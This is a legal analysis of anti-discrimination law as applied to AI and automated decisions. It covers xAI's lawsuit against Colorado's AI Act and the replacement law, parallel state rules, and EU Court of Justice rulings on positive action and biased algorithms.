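xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) concentrates on free speech. Its chatbot, Grok, counted as high-risk because employers can use it to screen résumés. The company argued that Colorado, by banning some discrimination and exempting the rest, was forcing it to make Grok's answers conform to the state's views on racial justice. This claim seems stronger for what a chatbot writes about race than for a score that ranks job applicants, which a court might treat as conduct.

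xAI also argued that the Act regulated business outside Colorado, violated equal protection and was too vague. It asked, for example, how far back "historical discrimination" goes, and whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century.

On 24 April the federal government joined the case, relying only on equal protection. The Justice Department (2026) objected both to the duty to prevent unintended disparate impact and to the exemption. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), its two claims are that the Act "compels discrimination" and "authorizes discrimination". President Trump had already accused the Act of forcing models to produce false results in an executive order in December 2025.

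Colorado's leaders were reluctant to defend the law. Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed it, and Weiser had called it "really problematic". On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement that no party opposed. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, also covers any law that replaced the Act in the same legislative session.

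The legislature introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, four days later, and Polis signed it on 14 May. According to Ogletree Deakins, the new law drops the duty of care, the risk programme and the annual assessments. The Senate's 6 May text, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contained no diversity exemption, and none appears in the official summary of the final law.

From 1 January 2027, the new law will instead require companies to tell people when software materially influences a decision about them. Someone who is turned down can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request a review by a person with authority to change the decision.

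People can still bring discrimination claims under existing law, but the new statute divides fault between the developer and the deployer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended or marketed it. The statute also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. These rules partly address the problem in Mobley's case against Workday, where the vendor and the employer can each blame the other. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the liability rules may lead companies to keep safeguards the legislature no longer requires.

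The lawsuit is still open. Under the April order, xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules. By 16 November it had not done so, and no court had ruled on the equal protection claims or any others. The duty and the exemption are both gone, so xAI may have nothing left to challenge with those claims.

The pause could also delay enforcement of the new law beyond its start date. Weiser cannot act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request. If he adopted the rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to file, and the new law would already be in effect but unenforceable. The order's wording is not limited to xAI, though Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as covering enforcement against xAI. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making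 Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for a year to comply or a grace period. If the order protects every company, businesses already have a grace period of uncertain length.

### Did the duty compel discrimination?

The department argued that nearly every system produces gaps between groups, so companies would adjust their systems until the gaps disappeared. In its complaint, quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it predicted that "demographic calibration" would become "the standard for compliance". The Office of Legal Counsel made the same argument against disparate impact under Title VII six weeks later.

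The hiring example shows why a company might behave this way. The blind model rejects 300 people from group B. According to xAI, the penalty was $20,000 per violation, so the company would owe $6 million if a court counted each rejection as a violation. If the company equalised selection rates, it would hire 18 fewer good workers. If each of those workers is worth $20,000 to the company, it would lose $360,000, which equals the expected cost of a 6% chance of paying the full penalty, so a cautious manager might well equalise the rates.

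The best answer relies on the word "unlawful". The Act forbade only gaps that were already illegal or might be. The blind model's scores predict success equally well in both groups, so its gap would probably be lawful. The company could then have met its duty by assessing the model and recording the results, without changing it. If the assessment found an input that excluded people from B for no good reason, the company could have removed that input for everyone.

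Separate cut-offs for the two groups, however, would have been a risky way to comply. With them, 60 high scorers in A would miss out on jobs because of their group, and the definition protected those people too. The exemption would not have helped, since diversity is never the sole purpose of a hiring model. Those 60 people could also sue under Title VII, and the manager's sum does not include the cost of those lawsuits.

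The law did require a company to act on a mere risk of illegality, before any judge had found a gap unlawful, and the department could raise this in reply. But any duty of reasonable care requires people to act before a court has ruled. The complaint about false results is also too broad, because in the earlier example of two equally accurate models, the company could narrow its gap and still expect 320 successes.

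The argument therefore depends on whether companies would have responded to the law's text or to their fear of being sued. Nobody can check which, because the duty never applied to anyone.

### Did the exemption authorise discrimination?

The department's second argument is that a state approves intentional discrimination if it bans discrimination by AI but excuses it when the purpose is diversity. This argument doesn't depend on predicting how companies behave. Colorado would have struggled to justify the exemption under strict scrutiny, because it made no findings about particular discrimination and "historical discrimination" is much too general a reason.

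Colorado's strongest reply is that the exemption only removed some conduct from the Act's reach and did not legalize anything that other laws forbid. Title VII, including its ban on adjusted test scores, and Colorado's own discrimination law would still have applied. xAI concedes in its complaint, while making a different argument, that the Act did not impair compliance with other discrimination laws.

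The exemption was also about expanding a pool, which in hiring usually means attracting applicants rather than choosing among them. Suppose the company in the hiring example uses AI to advertise its jobs more widely, and the number of applicants from B doubles to 800 with the same mix of scores. There are now 500 high scorers, 300 from A and 200 from B. If the company fills its 400 jobs by lottery among the high scorers, it hires about 240 people from A and 160 from B, and still expects 320 successes.

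B gains 60 jobs without anyone facing a different cut-off. A's applicants lose 60 because they face more competition, which the appeals court in Duffy v. Wolle did not regard as a legal harm. The selection rates are now 40% and 20%, so the impact ratio is still 0.50 and an audit of selection rates would show no improvement.

The reply is weaker for customers than for applicants. A bank's customers are the people whose loans it approves, so a bank that lowered the cut-off for one group could claim to be expanding its customer pool. The words "sole purpose" would exclude most lending models from the exemption, since they also exist to make money, but perhaps not a separate model built only to approve more people from that group.

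Lawful outreach did not need an exemption, because the Act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact. The department could argue that the exemption must therefore excuse something unlawful. Colorado could answer that legislatures often add exemptions for reassurance. The Act's exemption for self-testing supports this answer, because testing a model for discrimination is not normally unlawful either.

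The department's second argument still seems stronger than its first, at least for a system that uses race to choose whom to invite. Suppose one company invites only members of B to redress past discrimination, and another invites only members of A because it prefers them. Under the Act, Colorado could have penalised the second company but not the first. An anti-subordination lawyer would defend treating them differently, but under current constitutional law the state would need a compelling reason to do so. Colorado could have avoided much of the problem by limiting the exemption to outreach open to everyone.

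### Other rules on AI and unequal results

Illinois, California and New Jersey also have rules that apply to unequal results from AI, but none of them specifically exempts AI that increases diversity. The department could use its first argument against all three, but its second doesn't obviously apply to them. The table also includes a federal order on the AI that government agencies buy.

| Rule | In force | How it treats unequal results | Principle it is closer to |
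|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Never | Duty to prevent unlawful gaps, with an exemption for diversity | Each principle in a different clause |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due 1 January 2027 | Leaves them to existing law | Neither |
| Illinois employment AI law | 1 January 2026 | Bans AI with discriminatory effects | Anti-subordination on effects, anti-classification on zip codes |
| California employment regulations | 1 October 2025 | Employer must justify them | Anti-subordination on results, anti-classification on treatment |
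| New Jersey disparate impact rules | 15 December 2025 | Organisation must justify them | Anti-subordination |
| Federal procurement order | July 2025 | Does not regulate them | Anti-classification |

The Illinois law, an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion.

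The zip code ban is easy to understand but narrow, since it names only one of many possible proxies. It applies whichever group benefits, so an Illinois employer that gave extra points to applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods to hire more Black workers would probably break it. The Philadelphia schools that favoured certain zip codes faced a similar objection under the Constitution. The ban is less clear about a model that uses zip codes to predict long commutes and produces results that happen to track race, because the employer may be using the zip code "as a proxy" only for distance.

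California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, instead applied the existing bans on intentional discrimination and unjustified disparate impact to automated systems. Courts may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

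These rules give employers a reason to measure results by group, which the anti-classification principle allows as long as nobody's treatment changes. They also make secrecy costly. Workday persuaded a judge that attorney-client privilege protected its bias tests, but a company that wants credit for its testing in California will probably have to show the tests to the court. (Separate California privacy rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains.)

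New Jersey's rules come closest to the law of Griggs, and they cover housing, lending and businesses open to the public as well as employment. An organisation whose practice has a disparate impact must show that the practice is necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose. Even then, the practice is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that purpose. The state adopted these rules in the same month that the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules. A New Jersey police force or landlord can therefore face a claim over unequal results that the federal government would no longer bring.

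President Trump's July 2025 procurement order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", applies to large language models that federal agencies buy. It requires vendors to supply models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid. In line with anti-classification, the order criticizes both discrimination by race or sex and changes to the racial make-up of a model's outputs, such as pictures of historical figures.

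The order goes further than anti-classification requires, because it also objects to ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. A person can reject racial preferences and still think past discrimination explains a gap in test scores. The order still lets a model express contested judgments when a user asks for them, and it does not regulate how private employers hire.

Neutrality is also hard to define on questions where the two principles conflict, such as the one about recruiting management analysts in Wang and colleagues' test. Declining to favour any group is probably the safest answer for a vendor that sells to the government, but it would be scored as wrong on that test.

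## What preferences for a group has the EU Court of Justice accepted?

Colorado's exemption for diversity never took effect, but the European Union has had a comparable one in its treaties since 1999. The clause, now Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, concerns men and women at work. Under it, the principle of equal treatment does not prevent a member state from giving "specific advantages" to the under-represented sex. These may make it easier to pursue an occupation, or prevent or compensate for disadvantages in a career. The stated aim is "full equality in practice", which is close to anti-subordination.

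Article 23 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, and the equality directives contain similar clauses. The 2006 directive on sex equality at work refers back to the treaty. Two directives from 2000 let member states prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation.

These clauses permit positive action but generally do not require it, so a member state that allows no preferences is usually within its rights. The clauses are also addressed to member states, so a company that wants to favour a group has to check that national law allows it.

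The treaty clause refers to the "under-represented sex", so men could benefit from it in nursing or primary teaching. The member states attached a declaration saying that such measures should "in the first instance" aim to improve the situation of women, evidently because they saw that a symmetric rule might help the wrong group.

### Six judgments on preferences for women

Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glissmann both worked for the parks department in Bremen, Germany, and wanted the same promotion. A conciliation board found them equally qualified. Bremen's law required the city to choose the woman, Glissmann, because women held fewer than half of the jobs at that level.

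In *Eckhard Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995), the EU Court of Justice held that Bremen's law broke the 1976 directive on equal treatment of men and women. The directive had an exception for measures that promote equal opportunity, but the Court read it strictly because it limits an individual right. It held that a rule giving women "absolute and unconditional priority" fell outside the exception. The law also aimed at equal numbers of men and women, while the exception covered only measures that give women an equal chance to compete. Women's rights advocates condemned the judgment and promised to fight for a change to the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *European Court Rejects Using Quotas to Hire and Promote Women*. The clause that is now Article 157(4) of the treaty came into force four years after the judgment.

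By then the Court had softened its position. North Rhine-Westphalia, another German state, had turned down a teacher, Hellmut Marschall, for promotion and chosen an equally qualified woman. Its law resembled Bremen's, but a saving clause gave the woman priority only "unless reasons specific to an individual [male] candidate tilt the balance in his favour". In *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the Court accepted such a rule on two conditions. First, every man who is as well qualified as the woman must receive an objective assessment that considers everything specific to the candidates and can override her priority. Second, the criteria in that assessment must not discriminate against women.

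The Court also explained why a preference between equally qualified candidates might be fair. When a man and a woman are equally qualified, employers tend to promote the man because they expect the woman to interrupt her career, work less flexible hours or take time off to have children. Their equal qualifications therefore do "not mean that they have the same chances". The state added that employers often break ties by age, seniority or who supports a family, which also tends to favour men. The argument is a good one, since an employer with one job and two equal candidates has to break the tie somehow.

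France and the United Kingdom objected that the saving clause would matter only in exceptional cases, so the woman would normally still win because of her sex. They also thought the clause was too vague. Their first objection has some force, because the Court's second condition rules out many of the reasons employers had traditionally used to prefer a man.

*Georg Badeck and Others* (2000) made it clearer which reasons remain. Forty-six members of the state parliament of Hesse had challenged a law on women in the public service. It set binding targets, and where a man and a woman were equally qualified, the woman got the job if the target required it and "no reasons of greater legal weight" stood in the way. Hesse named five groups of people who could come first:

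- former public employees who had left to care for family
- part-time employees who had cut their hours for the same reason and wanted full-time work
- former soldiers who had volunteered for at least twelve years
- people with serious disabilities
- people who had been out of work for a long time

The Court held that this priority was not absolute and unconditional, and left the German court to check that candidates received an individual assessment. It also accepted several other parts of the law. For temporary academic posts, the target for women could be at least their share of graduates in the subject, which ties the target to the number of women trained for the work. (The US Supreme Court made a similar comparison in Johnson.) Hesse could also reserve half of its training places for women in occupations where they were under-represented, since men could still train with private employers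 and could take the reserved places if too few women applied. It could guarantee interviews to qualified women because an interview gives them an opportunity to compete for a job without guaranteeing that they get it.

The Court set a limit just over three months later, in a case about a professorship. Sweden had created 30 professors' posts to speed up the appointment of women. Universities filling these posts had to choose a sufficiently qualified woman over a better qualified man, unless the difference was so great that choosing her would breach the requirement of objectivity in public appointments. At the University of Göteborg, the selection board ranked Leif Anderson first on scientific merit, by five votes to three, but recommended Georgia Destouni after taking the rule into account. When Destouni withdrew, the head of the university appointed Elisabet Fogelqvist. Most of the board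 thought the gap between Fogelqvist and Anderson was considerable, but the head of the university thought it was small enough for the rule to allow her appointment.

In *Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000), the Court rejected the Swedish rule. Nobody could say precisely how large a difference in merit the rule allowed, so the choice among sufficiently qualified candidates ultimately depended on sex. Limiting the rule to a few posts did not make it lawful. The new treaty clause did not justify it either, because the method was disproportionate "on any view". The Court did accept a preference between candidates of "equivalent or substantially equivalent merits", provided that each received an individual assessment.

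*Lommers* (2002) dealt with working conditions. The Dutch agriculture ministry employed 11,251 people, of whom only 2,792 were women, and it reserved 128 subsidised nursery places for its female employees' children. Men could apply only in an emergency. The Court accepted this because affordable childcare was scarce, and women were more likely than men to give up their jobs for lack of it. There was a waiting list even for women, and fathers could still look for a nursery elsewhere. But fathers bringing up children alone had to have access on the same terms as women.

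The Court conceded that the scheme might help perpetuate the traditional division of roles between men and women. A supporter of anti-subordination could oppose the scheme because it treats childcare as a mother's problem. The Court still considered the scheme proportionate, given the shortage of childcare places.

In Briheche (2004), the Court considered a French age limit of 45 for certain civil service exams. France waived the limit for some groups, including widows who had not remarried and needed to work. Serge Briheche, a widower with a dependent child, asked for the same exemption. The Court held that France could not reserve it for widows, because the rule automatically and unconditionally favoured them over widowers in the same situation.

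### Equal merit, and who defines it

These judgments give a working test for any preference in choosing who gets a job:

1. The preferred candidate must be as well qualified as the others, or nearly so.
2. Membership of the group must not settle the result automatically.
3. Every candidate must receive an individual assessment, based on criteria that a court can review.

The group must also face a real disadvantage, and the help must be proportionate to it. The Court has more readily accepted help that comes before the decision, such as training, interviews and childcare, but it has still considered whether men have other options.

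Under this test, the Court starts from anti-classification, because equal treatment is the individual's right and positive action is an exception to it. A member state can pursue an anti-subordination aim within that exception. The exception seems narrow, since it seldom applies to a group that has had worse schools. If group B in the hiring example has fewer high scorers for that reason, its members will often score lower than their competitors, so there will be no tie for the preference to break.

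But the Court also lets a member state change what counts as merit. Hesse gave credit for skills gained by caring for relatives, if they were useful in the job. It counted seniority only where it mattered to the work, and did not hold part-time work or childcare leave against anyone. The Court observed in Badeck that such criteria are neutral in wording but generally favour women, and that they are meant to produce equality that is "substantive rather than formal". Nobody had challenged the criteria in that case, but the Court called them legitimate again in Abrahamsson, as long as they are transparent and open to review.

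In Badeck, the Court counted the aim of helping women in favour of the neutral criteria, whereas American lawyers disagree about whether an employer may choose a neutral criterion because of who will benefit. For a developer, the Court's position may matter more than the right to break ties. A developer who stops a model from penalising career gaps for childcare is doing something the Court has described with approval, at least where sex is concerned.

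### Three preferences in a ranking model

Suppose that group B in the hiring example consists of women, that women are under-represented at the company, and that national law allows positive action. The table applies the Court's judgments to several designs.

| Design | Closest judgment | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The software picks the woman in every tie | Kalanke | Unlawful |
| The software marks near-ties, and a person reads the files and may choose either candidate | Marschall, Abrahamsson | Lawful |
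| Women receive a bonus of 0.4 | Abrahamsson | Unlawful |
| Women receive a bonus of 0.02 | Kalanke | Unlawful, unless a person can override it |
| All qualified women receive an interview | Badeck | Probably lawful |
| Half of the training places go to women, and men can train elsewhere | Badeck | Probably lawful |

The bonus of 0.4 fails because a woman with a 0.5 chance of success would outrank a man with a 0.8 chance. A bonus of 0.02 changes only close decisions, such as between a woman at 0.79 and a man at 0.80. Their merits may well be substantially equivalent, but she would win every time without anyone having considered him individually, which is the fault the Court found in Bremen's law.

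A tie-break usually changes little. The example has exactly 400 high scorers for 400 jobs, so there is no tie to break. If the company had only 350 jobs and held a lottery among the high scorers, it would hire about 262 men and 88 women. If it instead chose the woman in every tie, it would hire 250 men and 100 women, with no fewer expected successes. The impact ratio would rise from 0.50 to 0.60.

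Real models produce finer scores than high, medium and low, so exact ties are rare and the effect of a preference depends on how close two scores must be to count as equivalent. The Court has never given a number. A company could use the model's margin of error, for instance by treating scores within 0.03 of each other as equal if differences that small are unreliable. It should set that margin before it sees the results and be able to justify it. If it widened the margin until enough women qualified, its preference would have the same problem as the Swedish rule, whose limits nobody could state.

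An employer can give a larger preference when choosing whom to interview. In the earlier example of a company with 240 interviews to give, 180 people from A and 60 from B scored at least 70. Suppose again that B consists of women, and that anyone who scores 66 or more can do the job, so that 96 women qualify. Under one version of Hesse's rule, the company could interview all 96 and give the other 144 interviews to the highest-scoring men. Using separate cut-offs of 66 and 73 produced the same numbers.

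A man who scored 72 and was not invited to an interview could argue that he was better qualified than a woman who scored 66, and that the Court's ruling refers to men and women with "equal qualifications". The company could reply that Hesse's law required only that a woman meet the conditions for the post. The judgment does not clearly settle which argument is right. If the company could hold 276 interviews, it could avoid most of the problem by also inviting the 36 men who scored between 70 and 72.

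### Can software assess an individual?

None of the six judgments involved software. A model can compare candidates one by one, and it applies the same criteria to all of them. A developer could turn Hesse's five groups into data fields, so that a man who had been unemployed for three years would rank ahead of an equally qualified woman. The Court requires transparency, and a record of every step would be easier to review than a committee's deliberations.

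Marschall requires an assessment of all the criteria specific to the candidates, but a model uses only the fields it receives. North Rhine-Westphalia deliberately worded its saving clause loosely so that officials could consider circumstances no one had predicted. A fixed list of exceptions doesn't allow this. Hesse's five groups were also fixed in advance, and the Court did not object to them, which supports using a list. But in Hesse, officials compared the candidates and could notice something in a file that the list left out.

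It is therefore safer to let the model identify candidates of roughly equal merit and have a person with authority choose among them. In the example with 350 jobs, this means reading 400 files. The reviewer also has to make a real choice. In Marschall, the Court told the German judges to examine how the state had applied its rule, and judges could examine a company's records in the same way. If the reviewer had confirmed the woman in every one of several hundred ties, a court might reasonably conclude that the preference was automatic.

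### The directive on company boards

In 2022 the EU wrote much of this test into *Directive (EU) 2022/2381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which aims to improve the balance of men and women among the directors of listed companies. EU Law Analysis, a legal blog, reports that member states had until 28 December 2024 to put it into national law. The directive set companies a target for 30 June 2026: the under-represented sex was to hold at least 40% of non-executive directorships, or 33% of all directorships.

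Large listed companies that miss the target have to follow fair and transparent selection procedures, according to the Government of Malta's *Women on Boards EU Directive*. They must set clear, neutral criteria and compare the candidates' qualifications. If two candidates are equal in suitability, competence and performance, the company should prefer the one from the under-represented sex unless weightier legal reasons favour the other, according to the law firm Elvinger Hoss' *Adoption of the Women on Boards Directive*. The directive took the phrase "reasons of greater legal weight" from Hesse's law and, as in Marschall, requires an objective assessment of the other candidate's situation.

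The directive goes beyond the treaty clause because it generally requires member states to impose the preference. If a rejected candidate presents facts suggesting that he or she was equally qualified, the company must show that it followed the preference rule. A company that falls short of the directive's percentages has to change how it selects directors, but it does not have to appoint a less qualified woman to reach 40%.

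It is hard to tell how much difference such rules make. EUbusiness reports that in 2024 women held 39.6% of board seats at the largest listed companies in countries with binding quotas, 33.8% in countries with softer measures and 17% in countries that had done nothing. These figures suggest that quotas work, but the gap between binding and softer measures is fairly small, and women may already have been advancing faster in the countries that adopted quotas.

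The June 2026 deadline has passed, but the directive remains in force until the end of 2038. A company that missed the target must keep using the selection procedure unless its member state has suspended that procedure. A state may do so if, by December 2022, it had already made enough progress or had equally effective rules of its own. Companies must also report on the make-up of their boards every year. The same rules apply to a shortlist of directors produced by software, so the company would need to know which criteria the software used and how it compared the candidates.

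### Ethnic minorities, and a comparison with the United States

All these judgments concern sex, and the Court has said very little about preferences for ethnic minorities. The 2000 directive on race permits measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin, in words close to the treaty's, so a court could apply the same test. But the reasoning in Marschall relied on specific prejudices about women's careers, so a member state would probably need evidence of a comparable disadvantage for the minority it wanted to help. Many European countries collect little data on ethnicity, which makes under-representation hard to show. EU data protection law also restricts the collection and use of such data.

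The nearest guidance comes from Cresco Investigation (2019), a case about religion. Austria gave members of four Christian churches a paid holiday on Good Friday, and extra pay if they worked that day. The Court held that this was not valid positive action, because workers of other faiths could also have important holy days that fell on working days, and they needed their employer's permission to take time off. This suggests that the Court would also ask why a preference helps one minority and leaves out another with the same problem.

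The EU test accepts more reasons for a preference than US law does, but it limits the size of the preference more strictly. A European public body can prefer an equally qualified woman because women are under-represented, without proving that it has itself broken the law. The US Constitution requires that proof from public bodies that favour a racial group. EU law is closest to the older American employment cases. Diane Joyce, who scored 73 against Paul Johnson's 75, would probably count as having substantially equivalent merit, and Kaiser's training programme reserved half its places much as Hesse did. Both systems would reject the larger bonus in the table. The permission to give such preferences is more secure in Europe because it is written into a treaty, while Weber and Johnson depend on an interpretation of Title VII that the present Supreme Court might abandon.

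## How does EU law treat biased automated decisions, and may developers use sensitive data to correct them?

The rules on positive action matter only to an employer that wants to favour a group. Most disputes about automated decisions in Europe concern the ordinary bans on direct and indirect discrimination. A company can defend indirect discrimination by giving a good enough reason for it. It cannot defend direct discrimination based on race or sex this way, because EU law allows only a few narrow exceptions. Whether a company can defend using a biased model therefore depends largely on whether the discrimination is direct or indirect.

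### Proving indirect discrimination

The test for indirect discrimination comes from a case about pensions at Bilka, a German department store chain. Bilka gave part-time employees a company pension only if they had worked full time for at least 15 of the previous 20 years. Karin Weber von Hartz, who had switched to part-time work in 1972, did not qualify. She argued that the rule hurt women, who worked part time more often than men because they were looking after a family.

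In Bilka-Kaufhaus v Weber von Hartz (1986), the EU Court of Justice held that if the rule affected far more women than men, Bilka had to justify it by showing that it met a real business need and was suitable and necessary for meeting that need. Bilka said it wanted fewer part-time staff because they tended to refuse late-afternoon and Saturday shifts. The Court left the German judges to decide whether this reason justified the rule.

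In the hiring example, the blind model selects 50% of group A and 25% of group B. EU law has no four-fifths rule, so a court would apply a looser test: whether the model puts B at a particular disadvantage. The company could answer that the scores predict good work. But the model is hard to call necessary if the company could use the equally accurate alternative, which hires more people from B. In the United States, the rejected applicant has to prove that such an alternative exists, whereas in the EU the employer has to prove necessity.

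A European employer can lose even when there is no alternative, if the harm to the group is out of proportion to the benefit. According to Nachbar, US courts do not weigh harm against benefit in this way.

Claimants rarely have a company's data, so EU law requires them only to establish facts that suggest discrimination. The company must then prove that there was none. In a 1989 case against the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, women earned nearly 7% less than men on average, under a system of pay supplements that nobody outside management could understand. The Court held that the employer had to prove the system was fair. A company that cannot explain its model's scores might also have to prove that they are fair.

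EU law gives rejected job applicants only limited help in proving discrimination. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born software engineer, and she wanted to know whether it had hired someone else. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that she had no right to be told, although a refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence against the company.

### Direct discrimination without a named trait

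A rule can discriminate directly even if it never mentions race. In the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, the electricity company CHEZ hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. It said the greater height prevented tampering. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter.

In CHEZ (2015), the Court held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. The Court left the Bulgarian authorities to decide whether this was so, but it listed possible signs, including the company's remarks that Roma were mainly responsible for tampering and its treatment of a whole district as suspect. Nikolova could rely on the ban on discrimination because the practice harmed her along with her Roma neighbours.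 According to Mondaq's *The European Court of Justice extends protection against discrimination by association*, the Court has since applied similar reasoning to disability at work.

An insurer that charges more in certain postcodes because of who lives there would therefore probably break EU discrimination law. If it charges more because of burglary rates, its pricing would at most be indirect discrimination, which it could try to justify.

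A dispute over Danish public housing tests how far this reasoning goes. Denmark requires housing associations to reduce the share of public family homes in "transformation areas". These areas have social problems such as unemployment or crime, and for five years more than half of their residents have been "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". Areas with the same problems but fewer such residents are exempt. Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen who faced losing their homes sued, and a Danish court asked the EU Court whether the law discriminated by ethnic origin. According to training slides from the Academy of European Law (ERA, 2026), the Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought the law discriminated directly.

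The Court of Justice of the EU was less definite when it ruled on 18 December 2025. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-417/23* (2025), ethnic origin depends on a set of factors such as nationality, religion, language, culture and background, and country of birth alone does not establish it. But a category that covers many ethnic groups can still be inseparable from ethnic origin, and the documents behind a law can help to show this. Residents of transformation areas also seemed more likely to lose their leases than people in comparable areas. The Court left the decision to the Danish judges. If they found no direct discrimination, they had to consider indirect discrimination, including whether the law pursued social cohesion consistently and respected people's homes. EU Law Analysis (2026) calls the Court's treatment of ethnic origin "a step forward but not quite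 there yet".

On 23 November 2026 Denmark's Supreme Court ruled on the same criterion in a separate case. A housing association in Helsingør had ended 91 leases to keep the Nøjsomhed estate from being classed as a "hard ghetto", the old name for a transformation area. The court held that the criterion is neutral and does not measure ethnic origin, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*. Ending the leases was therefore not direct discrimination, even if the association meant to reduce the share of non-Western residents. The court also found no indirect discrimination, according to its notice *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026).

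The tenants' lawyer told Jyllands-Posten (*Højesteret*, 2026) that the judges had read the law but not listened to his account of what happens in reality. The EU Court had left room for the Danish judges' ruling on direct discrimination. Their ruling on indirect discrimination is harder to follow, because they saw no evidence that particular ethnic groups were worse off, although the EU Court had said that the disadvantage need not fall on only one ethnic group. There were no reports of a final ruling in the Slagelse and Copenhagen cases by early December 2026.

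Under the EU Court's definition, a lender that asks only for country of birth is not using ethnic origin, as the Court had already held in a 2017 case about a Danish finance company. A machine learning model that combines birthplace, first language, name and religion comes much closer to the set of factors that make up ethnic origin under that definition, although each input might be acceptable alone.

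### Test-Achats and the price of insurance

The EU's strongest anti-classification ruling concerns insurers that openly treated men and women differently. A 2004 directive banned sex-based differences in insurance premiums and benefits, but let member states keep them where reliable statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged this exception, and in 2011 the Court struck it down, with effect from 21 December 2012.

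As in Manhart, the American pension case, nobody had to show that the statistics were wrong. Young women lost their lower premiums even though they had fewer serious car accidents than young men. But the Court's reasoning was narrower than the US Supreme Court's. The directive was based on the assumption that men and women were in comparable situations, and the Court objected that an exception with no end date would defeat the directive's aim. It did not say that every accurate generalisation about a group is unlawful, and EU law still allows insurers to price by age, for example.

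The ruling also did not stop insurers from using other factors that correlate with sex. Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of young men and young women, and the men cost it €900 a year on average and the women €600. Without sex as an input, it charges everybody €750. Now suppose it prices by engine size, which has no effect of its own on accidents, and 70% of the men and 30% of the women drive cars with large engines. Drivers of those cars cost €810 on average and the others €690, so the average man pays €774 and the average woman €726. Pricing by engine size therefore restores €48 of the €300 gap. A claimant could challenge this pricing as indirect discrimination, and the insurer would have to justify it.

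### Decisions on systems in use

Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal decided one of the first European cases about an automated score. In 2015 a lender refused a man credit to buy building materials online. It had scored him on his sex, age, first language and place of residence, and had not looked at his income. He had no record of missed payments, and would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish instead of Finnish. In March 2018 the tribunal held that this was discrimination on several grounds, prohibited the practice, and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the ban.

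This was a straightforward anti-classification decision. Neither men nor Finnish speakers are a subordinated group in Finland, but the tribunal still protected the applicant because the company had judged him by statistics about other people.

A court in Bologna dealt with the opposite fault, a score that ignored too much. The delivery company Deliveroo ranked its riders by how reliably they turned up for booked shifts and how often they worked at peak times, and let those with high rankings book their next shifts first. A rider who cancelled less than 24 hours before a shift lost points, whatever the reason. Three trade unions argued that this penalised riders for going on strike.

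On 31 December 2020 the court agreed that the ranking discriminated indirectly, and ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000. It held that a system disadvantages riders who are on strike or sick when it treats them like riders who simply didn't bother to come. Deliveroo had argued, in effect, that its software had no information about why riders were absent. The court replied that Deliveroo had chosen to ignore the reasons, since it did make exceptions for some accidents and for technical faults. Deliveroo had stopped using the system before the ruling.

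The Dutch and French decisions on Meta concern a pattern that its software learned without being instructed to. Employers who advertise jobs on Facebook can leave the audience open to both sexes, but Meta's software then decides who sees each advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. The campaign group Global Witness placed test advertisements and found that who saw them followed gender stereotypes. In the Netherlands, women made up more than 90% of the people who saw an advertisement for a receptionist.

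In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated indirectly on the basis of sex in how it showed job advertisements. France's Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion in October 2025, after a complaint that included advertisements for pilots shown mostly to men. Neither body can force Meta to comply, but their findings matter because they reject the defence that its software only reflected users' interests. A woman who isn't shown an advertisement for a mechanic's job loses the chance to apply and is unlikely to find out.

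### The dispute over what EU law requires of a model

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021) that many popular fairness metrics fit EU law poorly. They call a metric "bias-preserving" if a model that perfectly predicts its target will always satisfy it, as is the case with equal true positive rates. They argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, or equality in people's real opportunities, so a company that uses such a metric should have to justify treating the present state of society as neutral.

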